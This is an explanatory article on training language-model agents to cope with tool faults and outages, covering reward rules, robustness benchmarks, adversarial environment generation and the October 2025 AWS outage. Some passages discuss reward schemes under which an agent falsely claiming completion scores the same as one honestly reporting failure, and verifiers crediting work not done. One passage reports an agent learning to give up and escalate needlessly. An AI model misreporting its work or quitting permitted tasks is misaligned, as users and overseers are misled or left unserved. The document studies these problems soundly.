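The noise schedule also depends on this rule. If an agent solved 60% of clean tasks and recovered from every recoverable fault, but one noisy rollout in ten were impossible to complete, its noisy success rate would be 54%. Greater robustness could not close the 0.06 gap between the two success rates, so the noise would never increase again.

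So the rule makes good sense as engineering. But it also means that a full reward is always within reach, and an agent that stops to report a fault always gives that reward up. Rollouts can last up to 100 turns, which usually leaves time to try something else. Training on these tasks teaches the agent to persist, whether by repeating a search, checking a suspicious result or asking the customer again. These are useful skills, but training still includes no persistent outages, so the agent doesn't learn to recognise one.

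The examples that LongCat imitated before reinforcement learning had the same bias. For tool use, Meituan kept only examples that reached the correct final state, and trained the model to imitate only the good steps within them. *AgentNoiseBench* also requires every noisy task to remain solvable. An agent could therefore complete this training and testing without encountering a case in which it should stop. Neither Meituan paper reports what its agents do when a tool stays down.

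*Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), from a different team at Amazon, deliberately breaks the rule. It assigns each training episode to one of three situations. In the first, the original tool sometimes fails, but a retry can succeed. In the second, the tool stays blocked throughout, and the agent has to switch to an equivalent one. In the third, every route is blocked, and the agent should hand the problem to a person.

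Even so, they give no reward for correct stopping, because they worry that the agent would learn to stop too early. An unfinished task earns at most 0.3, scaled by the share of required actions the agent took. An agent that gets halfway through an impossible task earns up to 0.15 whether it reports the problem honestly or claims to have finished. Making the same call four times reduces the reward to zero, which discourages blind retrying but doesn't favour honest reporting. The agent's only instruction to stop is in the notes about tools and recovery that it reads during training.

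Chen, Nguyen and colleagues' training improved recovery. When the test included faults, training without the notes raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on new retail tasks from 20.1% to 26.4%, and its score without faults barely changed. The notes alone raised the success rate with faults to 36.9%, and training and notes together raised it to 40.8%. These figures exclude the impossible tasks because the benchmark's verifier can't count stopping as a success, so the researchers don't claim that their agent learned from its rewards when to stop.

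Their environment also makes a blocked tool easier to recognise than a real outage. Random faults never hit the same tool more than twice in a row, so after a third consecutive failure the tool must be blocked. An airline's flight search has no such limit, so three failures in a row could still be random.

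## Whether training on altered data prepares agents for new faults

Chen and colleagues tested NoisyAgent on the same kinds of noise it had trained with, but an agent in use will sooner or later meet a fault that nobody thought to include. To find out whether training helps with such a fault, a developer can leave a whole class of faults out of training and then test the agent on it. Zhou and colleagues ran this experiment with AgentRobustBench, a benchmark of altered tool-calling tasks, and ToolRL-DR, a training recipe that uses many of the same alterations. (The benchmark's name was RobustBench-TC in an earlier version of the paper, *When Simulation Lies*.)

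### An idea from robotics

*Domain randomization* (DR) means training across many random variations of an environment so that the real one is less likely to be unfamiliar. The idea comes from robotics. A robot that learns in a simulator often fails outside it, because no simulator gets friction, weight and lighting exactly right. Developers therefore have the software draw new values for friction, object mass, textures and sensor noise before each rollout.

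If ξ stands for all these settings and p(ξ) for the distribution they come from, training looks for the policy π (the rule by which the robot chooses its actions) that maximises

E_{ξ∼p(ξ)} [ J(π, ξ) ],

where J(π, ξ) is the average reward that π earns under the settings ξ. The policy can't depend on one exact value of friction, because the next rollout will have another. If the range is wide enough, the real world should be like one more variation. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube with a version of the method that widens the range as the robot improves.

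When the range is fixed, the environment remains stationary, and the formula gives no weight to settings that p(ξ) never produces. Any success in those settings must come from what the policy learned in others.

### Twenty-two ways to alter a task

Zhou and colleagues took 199 tasks from five existing benchmarks. Each task gives the agent a request and a short list of tools, and the agent has to make the right call. One request is "What is the capital of Brazil?", with separate tools for a country's capital, largest city and population. They altered these tasks in 22 ways, sorted by the parts of a POMDP, to produce 3,522 new ones. They then tested 21 models with up to 32 billion parameters.

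| Group | Types | Example at the airline | Typical loss of accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | 4 | The request contains typing errors, or a tool's description has new wording | Under 5 points |
| Action | 6 | The list has two tools called "search flights", one with the wrong inputs | 10 to 20 points |
| Reward | 6 | The customer wants the cheapest service, but the tool with "Budget" in its name costs more | About 40 points |
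| Transition | 6 | The first call returns an error | About 30 points |

The "reward" label is a little misleading, since the scoring rule never changes. These alterations affect only what the agent reads about a tool's cost or speed. Models often chose a tool because its name made it sound cheap, even though its description listed a higher price.

Most of the alterations have a precedent in bug reports from developers of agent software. In one report, the description of a flight-search tool mentioned direct flights, but the tool returned flights with one stop. For four of the 22 types, Zhou and colleagues found no exact match and relied on related evidence.

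### Training without runtime errors

ToolRL-DR modifies ToolRL, a published recipe that uses GRPO to train small models on 4,000 tool-calling examples. The model writes a call, and software scores the call's format, choice of tool and inputs. Zhou and colleagues kept the code and settings but replaced every example with an altered one, drawn equally from the 16 types in the first three groups. They trained a second copy on a mixture in which about half the examples were unaltered.

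Both sets leave out runtime errors because fixed examples can't represent a failed call and the attempt that follows it. Leaving them out also made it possible to test whether training transfers to them. The table compares five versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The middle column is the average accuracy over six kinds of runtime error, calculated from the scores for each kind.

| Further training | Ordinary tasks | With runtime errors | Drop |
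| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 |
| Supervised, clean data | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, clean data | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, half altered | 65.8% | 42.6% | 23.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, all altered | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |

Training on altered data reduced the drop from 31.5 points to 23.1, or by about 27%, although the model had never trained on a runtime error. Both models faced the same tasks, and a paired comparison found that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of tasks (p < 0.001). The 95% intervals around the two drops, each about 7 points either way, overlap, but they don't take the shared tasks into account.

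That test doesn't account for chance variation in training. Zhou and colleagues trained one model on each set of data and compared both with a clean-trained model that ToolRL's developers had released. The two new models had similar results, which gives some reassurance that the benefit wasn't due to chance and suggests that half the altered data is enough to produce it.

### Recovering lost ground

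The gain is much smaller compared with the untrained model, whose drop of 23.7 points was almost the same as the drop after training on altered data. The clean-trained model is a poor baseline because clean training itself made the drop larger.

The results look slightly better when measured by accuracy than by the drop. Out of 1,194 attempts with runtime errors, the untrained model succeeded in 443, the clean-trained model in 386 and the model trained only on altered data in 492. The last model had 106 more successes than the clean-trained one, but 57 of those only made up for what clean training had lost.

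Two other pairs of models show whether clean reinforcement learning usually has this effect.

| Model | Ordinary tasks, before and after | Runtime errors, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 57.3% → 70.4% | 36.8% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.8% → 63.8% | 37.1% → 32.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8% → 62.8% | 34.3% → 33.2% |

In every pair, accuracy on ordinary tasks rose and accuracy after errors fell. The falls are small, one point for Llama, and Zhou and colleagues don't report a paired test for them, so they could be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that the gap between the two accuracies grew. For the 1.5B model, it went from 20.5 to 37.9 points, and the intervals don't overlap. Lv and colleagues also saw this gap grow during training in their sandbox, but accuracy after an empty result improved there.

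### Credit for trying again

Zhou and colleagues think training on altered data made the model more persistent. After a runtime error, the model trained on clean data failed 808 times. In 380 of these cases it made no call, often telling the user to try again later, and in 428 it made a wrong call, typically to the same tool with slightly different inputs. The model trained on altered data failed 702 times, with about 240 missing calls and 462 wrong ones. It gave up in about 140 fewer cases, which led to 106 more successes and 34 more wrong calls.

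These counts are evidence that the model retries more, but they don't show why practice with typing errors and misleading names would have that effect. Perhaps the model learned to make a call even when something looked wrong. If so, it may have become more willing to call tools in general without getting better at judging when a second call is worthwhile.

The benchmark can't distinguish these possibilities because it scores the model's response the same way whatever the error. It replaces the result of the first call with a fixed error message and scores only what the model does next, giving full credit for the right call and none for giving up. One message is for credentials that are "invalid or expired", which repeating the call wouldn't fix, yet an agent that told the user to renew them would get zero. Another is for tool output that no longer matches its published format, which would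 normally still be true on the second attempt.

| Error after the first call | Untrained | Clean data | Altered data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timeout | 54.3% | 47.7% | 54.8% |
| Rate limit exceeded | 19.1% | 7.0% | 19.1% |
| Authorization refused | 19.6% | 10.6% | 21.6% |
| Server error | 39.7% | 33.7% | 47.2% |
| Unreadable response | 54.3% | 56.8% | 59.3% |
| Output format changed | 35.7% | 38.2% | 45.2% |

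All three versions were more likely to try again after a timeout than after a refused authorization, which is sensible because a retry is more likely to work after a timeout. Compared with training on clean data, training on altered data raised the score by 7 points after a timeout and by 11 after a refused authorization. If the model had learned to judge errors better, the increase should have been larger after a timeout.

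The scoring also makes the size of the drop hard to interpret. An agent that got 64.3% of ordinary tasks right and repeated its call after every error would have no drop. If it instead stopped after a refused authorization or an exceeded rate limit, it would score two-thirds of 64.3%, or 42.9%. That is a drop of 21 points, close to the 23 points of the model trained on altered data. Only a benchmark that rewards stopping, as AgentAbstain does, could show whether that model's drop came from caution or from poor recovery.

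Real tasks also take longer. Each AgentRobustBench task needs a single correct response, and the fault always occurs on the first call. An agent halfway through a booking would have to remember what it had already changed, and might face a fault that had not occurred in earlier calls to the same tool.

### What altered data helped with

Training on altered data had no clear benefit on tasks with duplicate or similar tools, even though six of the 16 types of alteration in the training data added such tools. The loss of accuracy on these tasks was 14.7 points after training on altered data and 14.3 points after training on clean data. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a 3-billion-parameter model may be too small to tell apart tools with the same name.

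Results also varied within the reward group, between two kinds of task the model had trained on. When a misleading name made the wrong tool look cheaper, accuracy rose from 19.6% after clean training to 46.1% after training on altered data. When the right tool had an abbreviated name and the wrong one had the full name, accuracy rose only from 6.9% to 11.8%.

In another test of transfer, Zhou and colleagues trained a model on only the observation and action groups and tested it on the reward group. Accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after clean training. When they included reward alterations in a training set of the same size, accuracy reached 30.3%. Training on only the other alterations thus gave a little over a third of the improvement that came from including reward alterations. It is clearly better to include faults that developers can foresee in the training data.

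### Faults copied from real logs

Collecting faults from working systems is one way to foresee more of them. For *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran agents on nine public benchmarks with realistic tools and logged 177,700 tool results. About 14% of the results (24,510) were errors, which they sorted into eight families.

They then built 557 environments based on popular tool services and randomly replaced some tool results with errors from the logs. The software picks errors the tool could plausibly produce and balances the error families so the agent also gets enough practice with rare errors. A perturbed task stays in the collection only if the verifier can confirm a recovery.

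Nine models attempted the tasks. Another model compared successful and failed attempts at the same task and wrote 1,170 reusable rules for recovery. Dong and colleagues created training examples by restoring an environment to the point just before an agent's first mistake, giving the agent the relevant rule, and letting it continue. If it succeeded, they kept the attempt but deleted the rule from the text, so that the trained model would learn to recover without being told how. In other examples, the agent restarts the task from the beginning or a simulated user corrects it. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using mostly clean rollouts and a few noisy ones. Unlike NoisyAgent, the method compares clean and noisy rollouts in a single group.

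The test was AgentNoiseBench, whose faults come from a language model rather than from these logs. The table shows results on its customer-service tasks for three models built on Qwen3-8B. EnvScaler was trained in synthetic environments without the Agent-Reflex method.

| Model | No noise | Tool noise | Share of score kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, no further training | 26.2% | 14.1% | 54% |
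| EnvScaler-8B | 37.9% | 20.8% | 55% |
| Agent-Reflex-8B | 62.1% | 38.4% | 62% |

Agent-Reflex more than doubled the score both with and without noise, so most of the gain with noise comes from being better at the tasks. It also kept a somewhat larger share of its score when noise was added. Averaged over both kinds of noise and both sets of tasks, Agent-Reflex scored 29.1% and NoisyAgent 25.9%, though NoisyAgent did better on the delivery and travel tasks (14.2% against 12.3%).

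These results are a weaker test of transfer than the one by Zhou and colleagues, because Dong and colleagues didn't leave a family of errors out of training and then test on it. They removed several parts of their method one at a time, and each removal lowered the score. But they didn't compare the logged errors with invented ones, so it is unclear how much the realistic errors contributed. The requirement for a verified recovery also excludes outages that no agent could get around.

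### Practice with the agent's own errors

Logged errors can become less relevant as an agent improves and starts to make different mistakes. *Robust Tool Use via FISSION-GRPO* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead creates recovery exercises from the mistakes an agent makes during training.

The agent first makes eight attempts at a task, as in ordinary GRPO. If it makes a wrong call, the software adds an error message and starts a new group of attempts from that point. Suppose all eight attempts to book a seat give the date in the wrong format. Their rewards are equally low, which gives GRPO little training signal. After a message that the date is invalid, perhaps three of the next eight attempts correct it, which gives GRPO both successes and failures to compare. The software uses the most recent mistakes first, so that training matches the agent's current weaknesses.

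A separate language model writes the messages for calls with the wrong tool or inputs. This model receives the correct call but must describe the problem without revealing the answer. Human reviewers judged that 96 of 100 messages met this requirement.

On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, Qwen3-8B scored 42.75% after training with ordinary GRPO and 46.75% with Fission-GRPO. Most of the difference came from recovering after errors. Among tasks in which the agent made at least one error, the share it completed rose by 5.7 points, while success without any error rose by 1.75 points. Fission-GRPO kept its advantage when both methods had the same number of updates.

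When every error returned the same generic message, accuracy was 44.0%, so practice at retrying accounted for less than a third of the gain. The rest depended on messages that identified the problem. Real services don't always provide such messages, and an outage may produce only a timeout.

Zhang and colleagues also train only on errors that the agent caused, where the solution is always to change the call. After a temporary server fault, the agent should instead repeat the call exactly. An agent trained too much on its own errors might change a correct date because the server timed out, though Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. The clean-trained model in AgentRobustBench often altered its inputs after an error in much the same way.

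### Repairs that don't generalize

Agents can also learn from failures without changing the model. A *self-evolving* agent writes lessons from its attempts into a memory, a set of instructions or the software around the model, and uses them on later tasks. Zhao and colleagues tested three such systems with ten language models on household tasks, shopping, web navigation and customer service. The agents learned only from failed attempts and never saw the verifier's judgment or a correct solution.

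The lessons helped agents complete some tasks they had failed, but brought little lasting improvement on new tasks and sometimes made results worse. Extending one experiment to 800 tasks didn't change this.

Zhao and colleagues found that many of the lessons were wrong. Between a quarter and a half of the updates, depending on the model and the tasks, gave the wrong cause. In one case, an agent concluded that it should give up and escalate after three unsuccessful explanations, even though other repairs were still available. When agents used only lessons that people had verified, they repaired slightly more of the original tasks, but in four of five comparisons they did no better on new tasks than with no lessons, because the lessons were too closely tied to the tasks they came from.

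Learning from successful attempts worked much better than learning from failures, even when the agent also received the verifier's feedback. This may help explain why Agent-Reflex and Fission-GRPO did better, since both include examples of what works after a failure. The comparison is loose, because Zhao and colleagues left the models' weights unchanged and studied difficult tasks rather than broken tools. Their results still show why an agent's success on a repeated task is poor evidence that it can handle a new fault.

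### Whether larger models are more robust

Special training would matter less if larger models coped with faults without it. Zhou and colleagues compared three model families at different sizes. Each cell in the table gives accuracy on ordinary tasks, then accuracy when runtime errors occur.

| Family | 8B | 14B | 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 | 67.3% → 38.0% | 74.9% → 49.8% | 75.4% → 37.7% |
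| LoopTool | 71.4% → 41.8% | – | 77.9% → 38.3% |
| MUA-RL | 67.8% → 44.9% | 62.8% → 42.6% | 68.3% → 46.6% |

The 32B models were the best in their families on ordinary tasks, but two of the three did slightly worse than their 8B versions after errors. Some of this may be caution that the benchmark doesn't reward. OpenAI's o4-mini, a 2025 model, made the right call in 62.3% of cases after a timeout but in only 9.5% after a refused authorization.

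The results for much larger models are more favourable. In the scores that Dong and colleagues reproduce from AgentNoiseBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 73% on the customer-service tasks and lost 16 points to tool noise, keeping 78% of its score. The untrained Qwen3-8B started at 26.2% and lost 12 points, keeping 54%. A weak model has few points to lose, so comparing drops alone can make it look robust. Rabanser and colleagues found that most of the newer models they tested kept nearly all of their accuracy when technical faults were occasional.

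These models differ from small open ones in training data as well as size. Within the families that Zhou and colleagues tested, a fourfold increase in size did not consistently improve performance after errors.

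## Environments that adapt to the agent's weaknesses

Random variation doesn't target an agent's weaknesses. NoisyAgent adds more noise as the agent adapts, but it still picks the affected tool results at random, so part of the training goes to faults the agent can already handle. A more direct approach is to have a second program search for conditions in which the agent fails, but the program can do this most reliably by making the task impossible.

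### Training against an adversary

In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots against an adversary that pushed them. In one task, a one-legged robot learned to hop while the adversary applied forces to its foot. The adversary lost whatever reward the robot gained. They took turns training, with one held fixed while the other learned. A permanently fixed adversary wouldn't have been enough, because the robot might have learned to resist only that adversary's pushes.

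The forces stood in for any errors the simulator might have, such as too little friction, since extra friction acts on a robot much like a push in the wrong direction. Pinto and colleagues trained 50 controllers for each of five tasks. In four tasks, these controllers received more reward on average than ordinary ones, even without an adversary. The fifth task was too easy to show a difference.

The developer has to limit the adversary's strength. Pinto and colleagues warn that very large forces make learning unstable, and that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the robot from succeeding. The developer therefore has to guess how much force is useful, and the right amount changes as the robot improves.

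### Regret and PAIRED

*Regret* is the gap between the best achievable score in an environment and the score the agent gets there. It is low when the agent already does well and also when nobody could do better. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) uses regret to train a program that generates environments. Its method, PAIRED, combines this generator with two agents. The *protagonist* is the agent that the developer wants to train, and the *antagonist* shows what score is achievable.

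A developer first supplies an environment with some settings left open, such as the positions of the walls in a maze. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The generator chooses the settings, which produces one particular maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt this maze several times.
3. The software estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
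4. The protagonist learns to reduce regret, while the antagonist and the generator learn to increase it.

If the generator walls off the goal, both agents score zero and the generator gets no reward. Its reward is highest for a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If the score includes a speed bonus, the reward also favors the easiest such maze, because the antagonist finishes it sooner. As the protagonist improves, these mazes stop earning a reward and the generator must produce harder ones.

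Three versions of the airline environment show the difference between minimizing the agent's score and maximizing regret. In the second version, the usual flight search is down, but the agent can book through a partner at extra cost, so the best possible score is 0.8.

| Environment | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everything works | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
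| Search down, partner available | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Everything down | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything down, correct refusal earns 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |

An adversary that minimizes the agent's score chooses the environment where everything is down. The agent gets zero whatever it does, so it learns nothing. A generator that maximizes regret chooses the environment with the partner, where the agent could gain 0.6 by finding the other route.

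The last row describes the same total outage, but with a verifier that gives a correct refusal a reward of 1. An agent that keeps trying now has a regret of 1.0, which makes the outage the most useful environment. Once the agent refuses reliably there, regret falls to zero and the generator returns to the partner. If the agent starts to refuse everything, its regret in the working environment rises to 1.0 and the generator goes back to it. Regret can therefore correct both too little refusal and too much, provided that the verifier correctly identifies when refusal is right.

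PAIRED only estimates regret, though, and the estimate depends on the antagonist. If neither agent ever refuses, both score zero during the outage and the estimated regret is zero, although the true regret is 1.0. If the antagonist refuses only rarely, the estimate would usually still be too low.

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on human-designed mazes the agents had never seen. On the two hardest, PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a score-minimizing adversary reached it in 10% and 0%, and those trained on random mazes solved neither.

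They also repeated the hopping experiment. As soon as the score-minimizing adversary reached full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there. PAIRED's generator kept the task possible without a limit set by hand. The mazes stay fixed once the generator has built them, but in this experiment the generator changes the forces at every time step, so the method also allows rules to change within a rollout.

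Using a second agent to estimate what is achievable takes a lot of compute when the agent is a large language model. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) uses one model for every role. As designer, the model writes an environment as a Python program, along with a hint, such as part of the solution. It then attempts the task with and without the hint, and its reward as designer is the difference between the two scores. A score of 0.7 with the hint and 0.3 without it gives a reward of 0.4. The reward for an impossible task is zero because no hint can help.

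With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best fixed-environment alternative across eight benchmarks in mathematics, science, code and reasoning. It also raised the score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of tool use, by 13.9 points. A hint could be about an outage as well as a solution, but a hint that every service would be down until tomorrow would raise the score only if the reward counted stopping as a success.

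### How Echoverse revises its worlds

PAIRED varies the settings of a simulator that already works. Pandya and colleagues point out that software written by AI agents has faults of its own, so a failed rollout in Echoverse may be due to the application, the task or the verifier. They therefore use each round of failures both to improve the world and to decide what the model should practise:

1. The model attempts the tasks, and the verifier scores the results.
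2. AI agents examine the failures, check whether each goal was reachable and the verifier was right, and group failures with a common cause.
3. Other agents repair the faulty parts and undo any repair that makes something else worse. They must not make a task less demanding to raise the success rate.
4. GPT-5.4 attempts the tasks in the revised world, and the small model learns to imitate the successful attempts.
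5. The small model's remaining failures start the next round.

In the lodging marketplace, EchoStay, agents couldn't reliably set the number of guests. With that control repaired, 78% of the affected bookings could be completed, up from 48%. In the chat application, the verifier no longer matched the data and could grade only 34% of tasks. After the repair, it could grade 99%.

Over two rounds of the loop, the success rate of the model trained for EchoStay rose from 16.2% to 38.5%. The increase reflects improvements to both the training and the environment, because Pandya and colleagues tested each model on the tasks in its own version of EchoStay. They could have tested both models in the repaired version, although they argue that the two effects can't be separated because repairing the guest control makes new tasks possible. In their main results, which appear to use the repaired version,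 the same small model scored 20.5% with only enough training to operate a browser. Training may therefore account for about 18 of the 22 points gained.

The two environments that each train the agent on a single interface control give clearer evidence that targeting weaknesses helps, because the test stays the same. Pandya and colleagues chose date pickers and search filters because their models kept failing on them. Training on date pickers alone raised success on unfamiliar types of date picker from 34.0% to 54.0%. It also raised success on unfamiliar filter panels from 62.8% to 82.1%, so the model had learned more than one layout.

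Echoverse adapts to the agent mostly by making its applications work better. If EchoStay's booking service went down, the triage agents would see many failures with one cause, and the repair agents would fix it. When the cause of a failure is unclear, Pandya and colleagues prefer a repair, because they consider a misleading task worse than a missing one. They also say that reinforcement learning requires stationarity within a training run. The worlds change between rounds, and the agent never has to notice a change during a task.

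### Building a separate environment for each weakness

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) builds new environments for the skills an agent lacks and leaves the original environment unchanged. A language model reads the agent's successful and failed attempts, lists the skills they require, and marks each skill as present, lacking or unnecessary in each attempt.

TRACE keeps a skill if the agent lacks it in at least 10% of all failures and if this lack is at least 20 percentage points more common in failed attempts than in successful ones. For example, if a task requires the agent to check a fare's conditions before changing a booking, and the agent skips the check in 60% of failed attempts and 20% of successful ones, the gap is 40 points. Comparing failures with successes helps to exclude lapses that don't affect the result.

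On τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, the analysis identified four weaknesses: reasoning about structured data, completing multi-step tasks, checking preconditions and calling tools precisely. Ten repeated analyses found the first three every time and the fourth eight times.

Another model then writes an environment for each weakness, with the same tools and rules as the original but new customers and records. Each skill gets its own *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that GRPO trains while the main model stays fixed. A small network then learns which adapter to use for each token. The table gives the results for Qwen3-30B-A3B.

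| Training | τ²-bench | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 32.9% | 26.0% |
| GRPO on the original tasks | 37.8% | – |
| General synthetic environments (Agent World Model) | 38.4% | – |
| TRACE, one skill | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| TRACE, all skills | 48.2% | 41.0% |

Practising one well-chosen skill was slightly better than general practice, and combining the skills was much better. The stronger Qwen3.6-27B also improved, from 50.0% to 59.1% on τ²-bench and from 68.0% to 73.2% on SWE-bench Verified. At least one of these skills, checking preconditions, matters when a task can't be completed, because agents that skipped it cancelled a flight before looking for a replacement.

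However, this method can find only weaknesses that the original environment exposes. If every tool works, no failed attempt will show that the agent can't recognise an outage, so a developer would have to break some tools before the first analysis.

### Wrapping an environment in EnvHarness

*EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts existing environments by adding a layer of software between the agent and the environment. This layer can change the starting state, block actions, alter results or join two tasks. The original application and its verifier stay the same.

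One household task is to put a clean mug on a desk. Before the agent starts, the layer can shut the mug in a drawer so that the agent has to search for it. It can also cut the description of the room to two sentences or remove the command that takes the agent straight to an object.

A language model called EnvRigger chooses the changes. It watches the agent attempt a task, diagnoses a weakness and writes a change that targets it. The agent then tries the altered task several times, and EnvRigger accepts, revises or rejects the change based on the results. It makes the task harder if the agent always succeeds and easier if the agent nearly always fails.

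This process controls difficulty well. In a test with 100 household tasks, Huang and colleagues targeted success rates between 40% and 60%. Only 6% of the original tasks were in this range, compared with 80% of the altered ones. This range suits GRPO, which learns most when successes and failures are evenly split.

In most of the experiments, the agent received written lessons drawn from its practice, and the model's weights did not change. The reinforcement-learning experiment used Qwen3-8B. The table compares practice in the original and altered environments.

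| Test | Original environments | Altered environments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Written lessons, household tasks of held-out types | 61.4% | 70.4% |
| Written lessons, SWE-bench Verified | 49.9% | 52.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, familiar household tasks | 81.4% | 87.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, household tasks of held-out types | 89.6% | 88.8% |

The difference on SWE-bench Verified is about the same size as the standard deviation across three runs, so it is weak evidence. In the reinforcement-learning results, scores improved on familiar tasks but barely changed on held-out types. Preparing for a new fault requires improvement on unfamiliar tasks, so these results also give little evidence of such preparation.

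EnvHarness could easily create a persistent outage partway through a task. Every call passes through the layer, so it could let the flight search work ten times and then return an error for the rest of the rollout. But EnvRigger's instructions treat an impossible task as no more useful than a trivial one, and require it to undo any change that makes success impossible. EnvRigger also can't change the reward, so an agent that correctly reported the outage would get zero from the original verifier, and EnvRigger would reject the change.

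### Invented faults and distrust of sound tools

A program that looks for weaknesses may introduce faults that no real system has. In one demonstration, Huang and colleagues told EnvRigger that a coding agent damaged the indentation of Python files when it edited them with sed, a standard text-editing command. EnvRigger made the environment silently add a stray space to two files whenever the agent used sed, which the real command doesn't do.

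The resulting lesson was to use a Python script instead of sed or the similar command awk. This would avoid the original mistake but also keep the agent from using two sound tools, including awk, which the environment had never tampered with. Pandya and colleagues warn that an accidental bug can have the same effect, because an agent may learn to avoid a valid feature that was broken during training.

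Developers can rely less on invented faults by drawing faults from real logs, as Agent-Reflex does. EnvHarness has a partial safeguard because it changes the starting state only through actions the environment already allows, so the mug in the drawer could occur, even if the altered sed could not.

Training also doesn't have to match real use exactly. PAIRED's agents trained on generated mazes and solved some that people had designed. This is encouraging, but both kinds of maze follow the same rules. An invented outage may affect different services, produce different errors and last for a different length of time than a real one.

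Distrust of the tool is harder to prevent. Mixing in rollouts where the tool works helps only if avoiding it lowers the agent's score. If the agent's Python script works as well as sed, the verifier gives both full marks. If using the script loses a tenth of the score, the regret is only 0.1, and a generator will usually find a larger weakness elsewhere. It would be better for the agent to learn to check the file after editing it, which protects against a faulty tool without giving up a working one. A developer could teach this by making the tool fail only occasionally and giving a higher score to an agent that uses it and checks the result.

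### Verifiers that no longer fit

When the environment changes, its verifier may stop working properly, as happened in Echoverse's chat application. A verifier that gives credit for work the agent didn't do is even more harmful, because training will reinforce whatever earned it.

Pandya and colleagues respond by repairing the verifier along with the application. Huang and colleagues avoid the problem by keeping the original verifier, which people wrote and tested. This works as long as the altered task has the same goal. Keeping the verifier avoids introducing new mistakes, but answers that become correct in the altered task, such as a refusal during an outage, are not counted as correct.

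A verifier for outages could use information that the agent doesn't have. The software that creates the fault can show which services are down and whether any other route exists, so the verifier can determine when refusal is right. It would still have to check that the agent reported the failure accurately and left no half-finished changes.

### When the adversary learns too fast

Training can break down when the agent and the environment both keep changing. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) notes that an adversary can learn faster than the agent, which leads to overly aggressive disturbances and unstable training. Regret removes the incentive to make tasks impossible, but it doesn't guarantee stable learning. Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED gives the protagonist the lowest possible worst-case regret if all the players reach an equilibrium, but they acknowledge that training may never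 reach one.

The newer methods for language models reduce this risk by changing the environment less often. EnvRigger tests each change on new rollouts before accepting it. Echoverse finishes its repairs before it collects new training examples, so the model learns from one fixed version at a time. TRACE also keeps each new environment fixed while an adapter trains on it.

Training in a fixed environment can also be unstable. When Kang and colleagues trained directly on τ²-bench with GRPO, the pass rate dipped to 35.4% partway through and ended at 37.8%, whereas TRACE kept improving with the same number of rollouts. Practising one skill at a time may have helped TRACE, because the reward then depends on fewer things the agent could get wrong.

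### What the generator can't change

A generator can vary only what its designers have made variable, so it can't search for faults they didn't think of. PAIRED's maze generator, for example, can move walls, but it can't make a door jam or the map go out of date.

Language models loosen this limit because they can write new rules as code. Liu and colleagues note that any computable environment can be written as a program, so SPADE's designer isn't restricted to a list of settings. The table shows the limits that remain.

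| Method | What it can change | What keeps outages out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PAIRED | Settings chosen by the developer | A fault that the developer didn't include |
| SPADE | The whole program, including its reward | No reward for the designer if a hint doesn't raise the score |
| Echoverse | The application, tasks and verifier | Repair of anything that blocks a task |
| TRACE | Tasks and records for a missing skill | Weaknesses found only in the original environment, whose tools work |
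| EnvHarness | Starting states, actions and results | Rejection of impossible tasks and an unchangeable reward |

TRACE also keeps the original tools' names and input formats, so its environments wouldn't prepare an agent for an airline that renames a field. A developer could relax that rule, or let EnvRigger accept impossible tasks, with small changes to the software. Rewarding the right response to an impossible task takes more work, because someone has to decide what the agent should do.

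## What a widespread cloud outage would ask of an agent

In most of these remedies, the agent has one broken tool and several that work. A cloud outage can break many tools for many agents at once and last longer than any task. On 19–20 October 2025, such an outage hit Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computers, databases and other services.

### Fourteen and a half hours in Northern Virginia

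The outage began at 11:48 pm Pacific time and ended at 2:20 pm the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. It started with DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services rely on. To connect to DynamoDB, a program looks up the database's network address in the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory. One AWS program writes plans for these addresses, and three copies of another program apply those plans.

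One of the three copies was running unusually slowly. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in force, but by the time it finished, another copy had applied an even newer plan. The slow copy overwrote that plan with its old one. A routine clean-up then deleted the old plan, and with it every address for DynamoDB in the region. The outage began with the same mistake that agents made in STT-Arena, acting on an observation that was no longer true.

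Engineers had to repair the record by hand. By then other services had fallen behind, and their backlogs caused new failures.

| Pacific time | What failed | What customers saw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11:48 pm – 2:40 am | DynamoDB's address was missing | No new connections to the database |
| 2:25 – 5:28 am | The system that manages EC2's physical servers was overloaded | Requests for new virtual machines failed |
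| 6:21 – 10:36 am | Network settings reached new machines late | Machines started but couldn't connect |
| 5:30 am – 2:09 pm | Health checks on load balancers, which share traffic among machines, alternated between pass and fail | Connection errors on some applications |

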